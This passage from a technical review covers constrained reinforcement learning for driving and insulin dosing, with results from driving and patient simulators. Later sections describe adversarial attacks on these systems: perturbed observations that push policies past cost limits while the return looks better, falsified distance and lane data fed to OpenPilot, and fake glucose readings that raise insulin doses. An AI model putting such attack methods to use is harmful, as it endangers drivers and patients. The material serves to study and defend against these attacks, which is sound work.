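Agents often did worse on the collection they had not trained on. Without the forecast, OnCRPO trained on nuPlan had a cost of 1.56 when it drove on nuPlan, but 7.61 when it drove on Waymo, where the scenes contain more vehicles and junctions. In that test, the forecast halved OnCRPO's cost to 3.81 but raised TRPO's from 2.95 to 5.43.

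*Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff) used traffic from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. In each 40-second scene, the agent replaced one recorded car. It had to keep a safe distance, avoid braking sharply without a reason and obey speed limits. Each time step in which it broke a rule counted as 1, and the constraint limited the CVaR of the total to 7.5.

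The constrained agents complied with all three rules about 90% of the time, more often than the recorded human drivers. An unconstrained agent never did, but its reward did not depend on the rules, so it was not trained to follow them. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn traffic rules from a constraint, but not that a constraint works better than a penalty for the same violations.

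The constraint did not cover collisions, which instead lost the agent 20 points of reward, compared with a gain of 50 for reaching the goal. When Wang and colleagues made the constraint more cautious, by averaging the cost over the worst 50% of outcomes instead of the worst 90%, compliance rose by two percentage points but the collision rate rose from 1.8% to 3.0%. They trained each version only twice, so the increase may be due to chance. But a constraint limits only the harm included in its cost, and an agent trained to obey one rule more strictly may become worse at something else. Wang and colleagues also tried a cost limit of zero, for rules that a car should never break, but training did not converge.

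### Low harm from little driving

A car that hardly moves rarely collides, so a low violation rate can be misleading. In the junction study, the agent with no safety measure completed about 3.6 trips per violation. The recovery policy and the filter with fixed margins had lower violation rates but completed fewer trips per violation, at 2.9 and 2 respectively. RUDC completed about 20.

The same problem affects constrained training. Hu and colleagues tested an agent that used TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier. It had 1.57 harmful events per trip, close to the best result in the study, but reached its destination on only 27% of trips.

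An agent can also keep its total cost down by failing early. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that ended up with slightly lower total costs in training, but the earlier method's trips were shorter and its cost per time step was higher. One version of the earlier method left the road on 45.9% of test trips.

Tetteh and Fleming started with an agent trained by PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a limit of 25 on the average cost per trip. Because the limit applied only to the average, individual trips could exceed it, and 39.2% did in the hardest MetaDrive setting. They then added feedback from a model that compares images with written descriptions, such as one of a car about to hit a barrier. Across ten training runs, the share of trips with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%.

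Part of this improvement may come from less active driving. The agent with the added feedback had no cost but almost no reward on 28.6% of trips, compared with 5.2% for the original agent. In a separate racing simulator, the image model's signals did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision, although Tetteh and Fleming had hoped they would warn of one. The signal meant to adjust the Lagrange multiplier barely changed it. The most likely cause of the improvement is therefore a bonus that the image model added to the reward, but the experiment does not establish how the bonus helped. In the easiest MetaDrive setting, adding the feedback raised the rate of very harmful trips from 14.0% to 32.7%.

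### Large end-to-end driving models

The agents described so far mostly receive a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. An end-to-end driving model instead turns camera images directly into a planned path or control commands. Many recent models of this kind are vision-language-action models, which build on networks that already process images and text. Developers usually train them first to imitate recorded drivers. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a further stage, post-training, meant to improve how the model behaves when its own actions determine what happens next.

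At this stage, developers mostly treat harm as part of the reward. *CLEAR* (2026) trains a model in the CARLA simulator on 100 million samples, which takes about six days. The model earns reward for progress along its route, with a factor between 0 and 1 as a soft penalty. A collision or running a red light brings a hard penalty and ends the episode. The car also loses all the reward it could still have earned, so it loses more reward from a collision near the start of a route than from the same collision near the end.

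*PerlAD* (2026) makes collisions one of four weighted terms in the reward, alongside lane keeping, progress and distance. *LaST-VLA* (2026) rewards a planned path for its overall score on a standard driving measure, for correct formatting and for ending near the right place. *DriveDPO* (2025) trains the model to prefer safer paths. None of the three sets a separate limit on the expected number of collisions.

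A learned reward can also include judgements about harm. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model to score driving, including whether it is legal. Reinforcement learning with these scores raised a driving agent's result on the Bench2Drive test from 40.2 to 51.4. But the baseline agent had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalising harm.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tests the collision penalty more directly by removing it. The agent learned only from the rest of its reward, which was based partly on a vision-language model's understanding of the scene. Over three training runs, it had fewer of the most serious collisions than competing methods that were also trained without the penalty. An agent can therefore learn some caution from other parts of its reward, so developers cannot assume that a low collision rate comes from a collision penalty.

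Explicit constraints are also beginning to appear. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains vision-language-action models with a Lagrange multiplier instead of a fixed penalty. It builds on GRPO, a common training method in which the model makes a group of attempts and learns from how each compares with the group's average. *SafeDojo* compares attempts separately on reward and cost before combining the results, so that a large spread in one does not obscure the other.

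This method still has difficulty with rare harm. If policy A from the original junction example made eight attempts, there would be about a 99% chance that none ended in a collision. All eight would then have the same cost, so comparing them would give the model no information about how to avoid a collision.

### Tests on real vehicles

Few of these studies go beyond the simulator. *CRLLK* (2025) trained a lane-keeping agent under a constraint and then ran it on a Duckiebot, a small educational robot. The robot drove around a simple loop, a zigzag course and a loop with obstacles. The test demonstrates that the policy works on physical hardware but does not measure how often it fails.

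Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, wanted a full-scale vehicle to cope with a pedestrian who steps out from behind another vehicle. They reconstructed real street scenes in a simulator, inserted a pedestrian and trained a vision-language-action model to copy a rule-based expert driver. After each round of training, they generated more examples of the situations in which the model still failed.

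In simulation, five rounds of training raised one model's collision-free rate during the critical part of the encounter from 39% to 76.5%. Without further training, the physical car passed safely in four of five trials, compared with one of five before. With so few trials, this could be luck. If five of the ten trials would have succeeded regardless of training, chance alone would give the trained model at least four of them about 10% of the time.

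The model improved by training on more hazards. The training included no risk-sensitive objective, cost limit or runtime filter. The model mainly learned to slow down before it reached the vehicle that blocked its view, and its braking after the pedestrian appeared remained limited.

Luo and colleagues also paired each scene with an identical one that had no pedestrian, to teach the model when not to brake. Without these pairs, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately.

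### What simulated traffic leaves out

Violation rates in a simulator can be too low or too high, depending on how the simulator controls the other vehicles. In the junction study, the other vehicles predict where traffic will be in two seconds and give way according to the rules of priority. They may therefore compensate for the agent's mistakes, and the agent can learn to rely on this. In the motorway study, the other cars repeat their recorded movements and never react, so one may hit the agent from behind when its real driver would have braked.

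Most of these agents also have unrealistically good information. Li and colleagues give both the policy and the filter the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so the test cannot include a case in which both overlook the same motorcycle. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the simulated distance readings. Even at relatively low noise levels, the cost of an agent trained with CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10, while the version that forecasts violations stayed below 3. Wang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their motorway test, where observation errors of up to 25% reduced rule compliance by only 3%. But random noise does not reproduce the effect of fog or a dirty camera, which can hide an object altogether.

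Finally, the violation rates are far higher than would be acceptable on a road. At RUDC's rate of 4.5%, a commuter making two trips a day would experience a collision or a traffic violation about every eleven days. That rate is also 45 times the collision rate of policy A, which was presented as dangerous in the original example.

A method that prevents four-fifths of violations when they occur on 21% of trips may not prevent as large a share when they occur on 0.1%. Frequent violations give an agent many examples to learn from, and those that remain may have different causes. Li and colleagues tested one unusual situation, in which three crashed cars blocked the junction. RUDC's uncertainty rose, the filter intervened more strongly and the car moved slowly past, but one successful trip is not enough to establish a failure rate.

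RUDC's critics also use only 32 quantiles, the lowest at about the 1.6% level, so they are too coarse to represent collisions that happen on one trip in 1,000.

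## Experiments on simulated patients

Researchers test a dosing agent on a simulated patient, whose digestion, hormones and drug absorption follow a set of equations.

### How a simulated patient works

Most simulated tests of insulin dosing use a family of models that researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova developed for type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the pancreas makes little or no insulin. The UVA/Padova simulator divides the body into compartments, such as the stomach, the blood and the tissue under the skin, and calculates how fast glucose and insulin move between them. In the version that Kwon and colleagues built for type 1 diabetes, the glucose in the blood (G) of a patient at rest follows this equation:

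rate of change of G = L + M − B − U − k₁G + k₂T

L is the glucose released by the liver, M the glucose absorbed from meals, B the amount the brain uses and U the amount lost in urine. The last two terms are the exchange with other tissues, which hold an amount T. Insulin lowers G indirectly, by reducing L and helping the tissues use T. An injected dose acts slowly because it must first pass through compartments under the skin.

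Each simulated patient is a list of numbers for these equations, including body weight, absorption rates and sensitivity to insulin. As an invented example, suppose that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL in one patient and by 60 mg/dL in another. If both start at 180 mg/dL, two units bring the first to a healthy 100 mg/dL and the second to 60 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL). An agent trained only on the first patient would not have learned to give the second a smaller dose.

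*Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists four parts of a complete simulation: the patient, a glucose sensor with realistic errors, an insulin pump, and the controller that sets the dose.

In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin systems, which adjust a pump according to sensor readings. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the simulator's developers had created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by sampling from the range of values found in people with type 1 diabetes. Laboratory animals would not reproduce that variation.

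Developers still need human trials, because a controller can do well in the simulator by relying on something that the equations get wrong. *Diabetes Technology* explains that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people. Simulation does help developers rule out poor designs and try extreme situations, and a simulated day takes less than two seconds. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* notes that the FDA has accepted the simulator only for preclinical tests of certain insulin treatments.

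### From one patient to nine others

Kwon and colleagues tested whether an agent trained on one patient under a constraint would remain safe on others. They simulated type 1 diabetes with a pump, and type 2 diabetes (in which the body responds weakly to insulin) with and without one. In each setting, they trained separate policies for a child, an adolescent and an adult.

Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single patient for five million five-minute steps, equivalent to almost 48 years of treatment. They then ran it for seven days on each of nine other patients in the same group, without further training. They repeated the experiment with eight constrained algorithms and three random seeds.

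Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index measures how dangerous glucose levels are and rises more steeply for lows than for highs. It is zero at about 112 mg/dL and reaches about 22 at both 50 and 250 mg/dL.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
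| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 → 20.0 |

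Seven algorithms met the researchers' clinical targets of more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5 on the training patients. All seven missed both targets on new patients. PCPO had already failed in training, so its small gain is not evidence of safety. The seven algorithms enforce their limits in different ways, yet their performance fell by similar amounts, which suggests that choosing a different constrained algorithm would not solve the problem.

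Training on one patient makes this a severe test. Kwon and colleagues justify it by the scarcity of data from real patients, but the agent has 48 years of treatment data and lacks only variety. Developers could easily generate hundreds of simulated patients for training, and the agent would probably then lose less on new ones. The loss of 8 to 13 points is therefore a poor estimate of what a carefully trained system would lose. However, even hundreds of simulated patients share the same equations, and a real patient may differ in ways that none of them do.

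The benchmark also does not show how much of the loss is due to the constraint, because it has no unconstrained agent for comparison. It has no policies trained on the nine new patients either, and some of those patients may be hard to control with any policy. Because Kwon and colleagues report clinical measures instead of the cost used in training, their results show missed clinical targets but not how often the policies exceeded their cost limit.

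Fixed rules partly protected even the agents in the table. The simulator rejects insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, requires an hour between doses and allows at most eight doses a day. Without these rules, the constrained policies might have done worse.

### A filter that forecasts glucose

To protect new patients without retraining, Kwon and colleagues added a runtime filter. The policy assigns a probability to each combination of insulin dose and carbohydrate amount, and the filter adjusts these probabilities every five minutes:

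1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the rescue rule described earlier calls for carbohydrate and no insulin.
2. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL the filter makes no forecasts, because small errors in this range made it recommend carbohydrate repeatedly.
3. At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely, pairs each with every carbohydrate amount and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair.
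4. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above a threshold set somewhat below 180.
5. The agent chooses from the adjusted probabilities. If the filter has found no danger, they are the policy's own.

A further rule discourages all but the two lowest dose settings while glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

The forecasts come from a neural network that has learned several typical patterns of glucose change. For each patient, the program finds the weighted mixture of patterns that best fits recent readings. This takes one short calculation and no further training.

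The filter's theorem links forecast error to the chance of hypoglycaemia. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than ε. If the filter permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then:

probability that glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL ≥ 1 − α

If the forecast is at least 70 + ε mg/dL and its error is within ε, the true glucose is at least 70 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues use a forecast threshold of 80 mg/dL, so ε is 10 mg/dL.

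Kwon and colleagues chose this margin because it is about twice the typical forecast error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. But in a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL, three times the margin, for children with type 1. For those children α could therefore be large, but they do not report it. Fitting the mixture to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10% compared with using the same mixture for everyone.

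Even a small α adds up over a week, which contains 84 two-hour periods. If each period had an independent 1% chance of a forecast error larger than the margin, the chance of at least one such error during the week would be 57%. Developers could also underestimate α by averaging over all forecasts, because an overestimate is what lets a dangerous dose through.

The theorem covers only actions that the filter has checked and permitted. The penalties are finite, so an unsafe action remains possible. At the weakest setting, an unsafe action that the policy would otherwise have chosen half the time still has a probability of about 0.7%.

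### Gains, swings and fixed rules

Despite these gaps, the filter increased time in range on new patients in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and treatment setting. The largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where PPO with a Lagrange multiplier gained 14.2 points to reach 93.0%, and CPO gained 13.5 points to reach 95.1%. The filter did little for PCPO, because it mainly adjusts the doses that the policy is already likely to choose.

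Glucose variability, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose in five of the 24 combinations. The clearest cases were in type 2 diabetes without a pump. With TRPO and a Lagrange multiplier, for example, variability rose by 5.5 points while time in range improved by only 0.7. Kwon and colleagues attribute such increases to rescue carbohydrate, which raises glucose sharply. The added variability is acceptable when the carbohydrate ends a dangerous low, but a filter that often needs to rescue the patient is acting late.

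They also tested a filter with fixed rules modelled on safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It calls for carbohydrate when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, blocks insulin doses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a dose when glucose is above 250 unless the patient already has at least two units of active insulin. The table gives the results for type 1 diabetes.

| Algorithm and filter | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
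|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no filter | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, predictive filter | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, no filter | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, predictive filter | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |

The fixed rules prevented more lows than the forecasts did, but caused many more highs. If glucose is 95 and falling just before lunch, the rule blocks the insulin that the meal requires, and glucose then rises sharply. The forced dose that follows can cause a low, which triggers more carbohydrate. For most algorithms, the risk index was worse with the fixed rules than with no filter.

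The benchmark result does not mean that commercial pumps make control worse. The benchmark's pump delivers background insulin at a fixed rate, and the rules can block only the extra doses, whereas a real pump with a low-glucose feature can stop the background supply as well. Kwon and colleagues also tuned the strength of the predictive filter's penalty for each algorithm, but describe no such tuning for the fixed rules.

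The experiment also does not show that forecasting produced the whole gain. The predictive filter includes the rescue rule and the rule that discourages larger doses, and Kwon and colleagues did not test those two rules without the forecasts. The filter intervened on about 30% of decisions for most algorithms, which means that much of the combined system's safety came from outside the trained policy.

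### Objectives and constraints for insulin

Other researchers avoid the problem of new patients by fitting the controller to each one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, trained an agent on each virtual patient for 30 days and tested it on the same patient for the next 14. The agent predicts the near-term risk ρ of each dose, from 0 to 1. It then scores the dose by mixing the highest and lowest estimates from five critics:

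score = (1 − ρ) × highest estimate + ρ × lowest estimate

The agent's estimates for risky doses are therefore pessimistic. Predicted risk also reduces the reward during training. A filter rejects any dose whose risk exceeds 0.25, unless all doses exceed that limit.

In ten simulated adults, the risk-aware method kept glucose in range 82.0% of the time, compared with 77.3% for PPO without safety measures. But glucose was below 70 mg/dL 4.2% of the time instead of 2.2%, or about 60 minutes a day instead of 32. In simulated adolescents, the method improved both measures, with 71.6% of time in range against 65.7%, and 11.2% of time below 70 mg/dL against 13.8%. A method that weighs risk can therefore increase time in range while also increasing time with low glucose, which is more dangerous than high glucose. The two agents learn in different ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect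 of weighing risk. Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the filter because they varied only its threshold. When they allowed riskier doses, time below 70 mg/dL rose substantially.

In *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) used an entropic risk objective to choose mealtime doses and weighted deviations below the glucose target up to five times as heavily as those above it. In ten simulated adults, median time in range was 90.1%, compared with 85.9% for the standard calculator clinicians use. Neither method caused low glucose in a typical patient.

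The benefit may not come from the risk objective. When Cai and colleagues set the background insulin 20% too low, their method's lead over the calculator grew to 13 points (84.7% against 71.7%), probably because it learned from recent days while the calculator kept its original settings. A risk-averse objective should help most when background insulin is too high and lows are likely. Time below 70 was 0.3% for their method and 0.5% for the calculator when background insulin was 10% too high, a difference that could be chance. The simulations did not include a version of the method without risk aversion.

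An earlier controller, described in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine* (Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou, 2016), also gave lows extra weight, counting them ten times as heavily as highs. It adjusted each patient's insulin once a day. Patients spent 95.7% of the time in range and only 0.27% below it, even with errors in reported meal sizes. However, a cautious fixed rule supplied half of each adjustment, so these results cannot be attributed entirely to the learned part.

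Two studies treated hypoglycaemia as a constraint. *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes a program that searches for the best mealtime dose while keeping the probability of hypoglycaemia low. Ten simulated adults had five mild episodes in total, none below 54 mg/dL, the threshold for severe hypoglycaemia. The program also worked in a second simulator with different equations, which is a stronger test than adding patients from the first.

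*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposes a limit on the learning process. The program may replace a diabetologist's dosing policies only if the chance that the change makes hypoglycaemia more common is at most 5%. It keeps the existing policies until it has enough data to meet that limit. This delays the benefit to patients, though the delay was fairly short in the simulations. The requirement suits medicine better than an ordinary cost limit in one respect, because it compares the new policy with existing care.

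### Treatments other than insulin

There is much less evidence from other simulated treatments. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to maximise CVaR in simulations of diabetes and HIV treatment. The method encourages the agent to try unfamiliar treatments by moving some probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. The amount moved is c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the treatment in that situation. If c is 1, the shift is 10 percentage points after 100 tries and 1 point after 10,000.

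Keramati and colleagues' agents found good policies substantially faster than agents that explored in simpler ways. But the experiments compared ways of learning a CVaR policy, so they are not evidence that optimising CVaR is better for patients than optimising the average. Keramati and colleagues limit the method to settings where bad outcomes are not catastrophic, which would rule out trial and error with many real drugs.

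Anaesthesia presents a similar control problem. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* compares insulin delivery to a closed-loop pump for the anaesthetic propofol. The insulin results do not apply to propofol, which requires its own patient model and definition of harm.

### What simulated patients leave out

In the simulator's 2008 and 2013 versions, a patient responded to a meal in the same way at any time of day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that these versions omitted daily changes in insulin sensitivity and the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning. The 2017 version added both, but researchers have continued to use versions without them. When Daskalaki and colleagues added daily changes in sensitivity to their test, time in range fell from 95.7% to 93.0%.

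Kwon and colleagues simulate daily rhythms, exercise and sensor noise, but their agent knows the time and size of the next scheduled meal. They warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the filter's forecasts. They also set the typical error in carbohydrate amounts at 10%, whereas Cai and colleagues cite evidence that most patients misjudge these amounts by 20% to 40%.

The main benchmark assumes that patients follow every recommendation. When they followed only half, CPO's time in range with the filter fell from 83.4% to 80.8%, still 3.6 points better than without the filter.

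Kwon and colleagues changed the model that the FDA accepted, so the acceptance does not cover this benchmark. For type 1 diabetes, they doubled the rate at which patients absorb carbohydrate, to make glucose harder to control. For type 2, they built their own version of the model. Comparisons between algorithms may still hold after such changes, but the absolute rates of high and low glucose apply only to this simulator.

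The filter's forecasting network also learned from the simulator in which Kwon and colleagues tested it, so it never had to make predictions for a body that follows different equations. Cai and colleagues tested their own forecasting program on records from 55 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and its average error after meals was 34 mg/dL. The program had only a few days of data per patient, so more data might reduce the error. But with errors that large, a margin of 10 mg/dL would give little protection.

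## Experiments with deliberate interference

The simulated patients had noisy sensors and inaccurate meal records, but nobody chose those errors to cause harm. To test security against an opponent who intends harm, researchers alter what an agent observes while leaving the actual car or patient unchanged.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Random errors partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose errors that all push the same way. The driving agent in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) receives 26 numbers at each step. Suppose its steering depended equally on all of them, and each were wrong by one small unit. If the errors went up or down at random, their combined effect would typically be about √26, or 5 units. An attacker who chose the direction of every error could make it 26 units. Random pushes to the left and right also partly cancel out from one step to the next, so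 after 200 steps the attacker's errors would have added up to about 70 times as much steering as random ones. A real agent can steer back when it notices that it is off course, but an attacker can also keep it from noticing.

A training constraint covers only the situations that arise during training, and an attacker looks for inputs outside those situations. CVaR accounts for bad outcomes becoming more likely, but not for altered inputs.

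### Attacks on constrained policies

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on policies that controlled simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the running task, the robots earned reward for speed and incurred a cost for breaking a speed limit or crossing a boundary. In the circling task, they incurred a cost for leaving a zone narrower than the circle. The policies were trained with a PID Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 5 per episode. The attacks changed each observed number by at most 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for the other robots. The table shows the average cost per episode over five training runs.

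| Robot and task | No interference | Random errors | Errors chosen to raise cost | Errors chosen to raise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant, running | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car, circling | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant, circling | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

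Without interference, all six policies stayed within their limits. Random errors made four of them exceed their limits, and both kinds of deliberately chosen error made all six do so. Three other constrained training algorithms had the same weakness.

The last column is surprising because there the attacker was trying to make the robot do its task better. The reward rose in four of the six tasks, from 561 to 625 for the running car. But any policy that earns more than the best permitted one must break the limit. At the junction, the equal mixture of policies A and B earns 8.495 and causes collisions at exactly the permitted rate of 0.05%. If an attacker makes gaps look wider, so that the car drives like policy A on every trip, the collision rate doubles. The average return also rises to 8.99, so an operator who monitored only the return would see an improvement.

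When errors were chosen to lower the reward, the average cost stayed below 1.2 in all four tasks for which Liu and colleagues report this attack. A robustness test that measures only lost reward can therefore miss the dangerous attacks.

They also proved an upper bound on the cost under attack. The bound grows with the size of the errors and with L, a measure of how sharply the policy's behaviour changes when its inputs do. If L is 1, the errors are 0.05 and each step costs at most 1, the bound allows the discounted cost to rise by about 160,000, although with their discount factor that cost can never exceed 200. The bound is useless as a guarantee, but it suggests that a policy can be defended by making it react smoothly to small changes and by keeping it well away from danger.

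### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, the agent practises on observations that contain deliberate errors and must still meet its cost limit. Liu and colleagues increased the size of the errors gradually, because a strong attacker at the start can stop the agent from learning the task. The table shows the results of training against errors that raise the reward. The cost shown is the higher of the two averages under chosen errors.

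| Robot and task | Cost, ordinary training | Cost, adversarial training | Change in reward without interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 184.1 | 0.04 | −11% |
| Drone, running | 79.0 | 6.6 | −35% |
| Ant, running | 120.7 | 1.6 | −15% |
| Car, circling | 89.2 | 2.2 | −39% |
| Drone, circling | 24.1 | 6.8 | −49% |
| Ant, circling | 80.6 | 5.7 | −34% |

Adversarial training removed most of the added cost, but three of the six policies still exceeded the limit of 5, and all six earned less reward without an attack. Training on random errors was no substitute. For the running car, it cut the cost under random errors from 16.7 to 1.0, but the cost under deliberately chosen errors was still 184.

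Later attacks undid some of these gains. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retested the hardened policies with a new attack and errors two to four times as large as those in training. The circling car's cost was 67 after adversarial training against reward-raising errors, compared with 97 after ordinary training. The running drone did worse with the hardened policy, which had a cost of 210, compared with 66 for the ordinary policy. This does not prove that hardening made the drone less safe, because the new attack worked badly on the ordinary policy, which had a cost of 129 under random errors of the same size.

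Another defence penalises a policy for acting differently on true and altered observations. One version had failed in the original tests, where the circling car's cost was about 90, but a policy trained the same way had a cost of only 0.8 against the new attack. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained policy for each defence, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the ranking of defences depends on the attack.

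In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied an attack whose errors build up over time. Under this attack, adversarially trained policies had costs of 25 and 29 in two tasks with a rolling ball, but less than 3 in two tasks with a car. A new training method, built for this kind of attack, estimates the worst cost that altered observations could cause. It kept the cost below 4 in all four tasks. But against the older cost-raising attack, which adversarial training was built to resist, the new method did worse than adversarial training in every task.

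A margin of safety may protect against a wider range of attacks. Fan and colleagues attacked cars while they were running, after a different algorithm had trained them to drive more slowly, which reduced their reward by 7% to 15%. Their cost was zero until the errors reached 0.20, when it rose to between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

Adversarial training thus reduces the harm from known attacks, but an opponent can switch to a different one. On this evidence, a constraint should not be called a security measure, with or without adversarial training. None of these experiments attacked a policy trained with a CVaR objective, so there is no comparable evidence in favour of risk-sensitive objectives.

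### Altered observations in driving

Researchers have adapted adversarial training to driving. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), one constraint limits collision risk when the observations are correct, so that training under attack does not worsen normal driving. A second keeps the car's response to an altered observation close to its normal response, for example braking at 6 m/s² instead of 5. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* uses a similar consistency constraint but allows only occasional attacks in training, because constant ones would dominate what the agent learns. Consistency helps against small errors, but if the altered observation leaves out a car, the policy needs another source of information to trigger braking.

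Constrained driving policies have the same weakness as those of the simulated robots. In MetaDrive, Fan and colleagues raised the average time above the speed limit from 0.01 to 11.9 steps per trip, while the return fell by only 4%. They also altered a small physical robot's processed camera data without access to its policy network. The robot then left its indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without interference and in all five with random errors of the same size.

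Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested the protection around a learned system rather than the learning. They connected OpenPilot, which steers and controls speed in ordinary cars, to a simulator and falsified its estimates of the distance to the car in front, the curve of the lane, or both. Without protection, all 120 simulated trips under each attack ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each form of protection prevented.

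| Protection | False distance | False lane curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, using the attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking, using a separate sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, limits on commands and braking with a separate sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
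| Learned backup controller, using separate sensors | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that independence matters. Both used the same braking rule and differed only in its source of data. The rule prevented every accident caused by false distances when it used a separate sensor, but fewer than one in five when it used the attacked data. Actual cars may fall in between, since *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports that most emergency braking systems combine a camera with radar.

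A safeguard with separate information still fails if it cannot respond correctly. Emergency braking cannot steer, so the separate sensor made almost no difference when the attack affected the lane curve. The learned backup had correct data and avoided nearly all collisions with the car in front, but it left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside in 66% of the trips with false distances.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Under the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but the driver and the other measures together prevented only 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking overriding the driver. However, the driver and the command limits without emergency braking prevented even fewer, 38.3%, so the command limits are a likelier cause.

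### False glucose readings

An insulin controller depends heavily on one sensor. In a hypothetical patient whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit of insulin, two units should lower a reading of 180 mg/dL to 100. If the true level is 120, the same dose lowers it to a dangerously low 40. If the sensor continues to read 60 too high, it will then show 100, and a rule that blocks insulin at readings below 60 will not act.

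In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested this danger with a commercial glucose sensor. Pumps supplied the sensor with fluid whose glucose level matched a simulated patient's, and the open-source controller OpenAPS calculated the insulin dose. When the researchers replaced the readings with higher ones, the controller increased the dose. The sensor did not shut down, although such sensors normally do when their readings look abnormal.

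The sensor's average error rose from 3.6% to 18.8%. Accuracy thresholds for these sensors are usually between 10% and 20%, so the sensor might have passed a check on average accuracy even under attack. The experiment used one simulated adult and three repetitions, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would injure someone.

Faults can cause the same damage without an attacker. Bird and colleagues cite a recall of sensors that read too low and left patients with high glucose for days. Reports linked the fault to 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths.

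Whether a runtime monitor can help depends on where the error enters the system. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) describes a monitor for faults and attacks in the control software. If the software requests an insulin overdose, a monitor with a correct glucose reading can detect the danger. But the paper acknowledges that false sensor data could mislead both the controller and the monitor.

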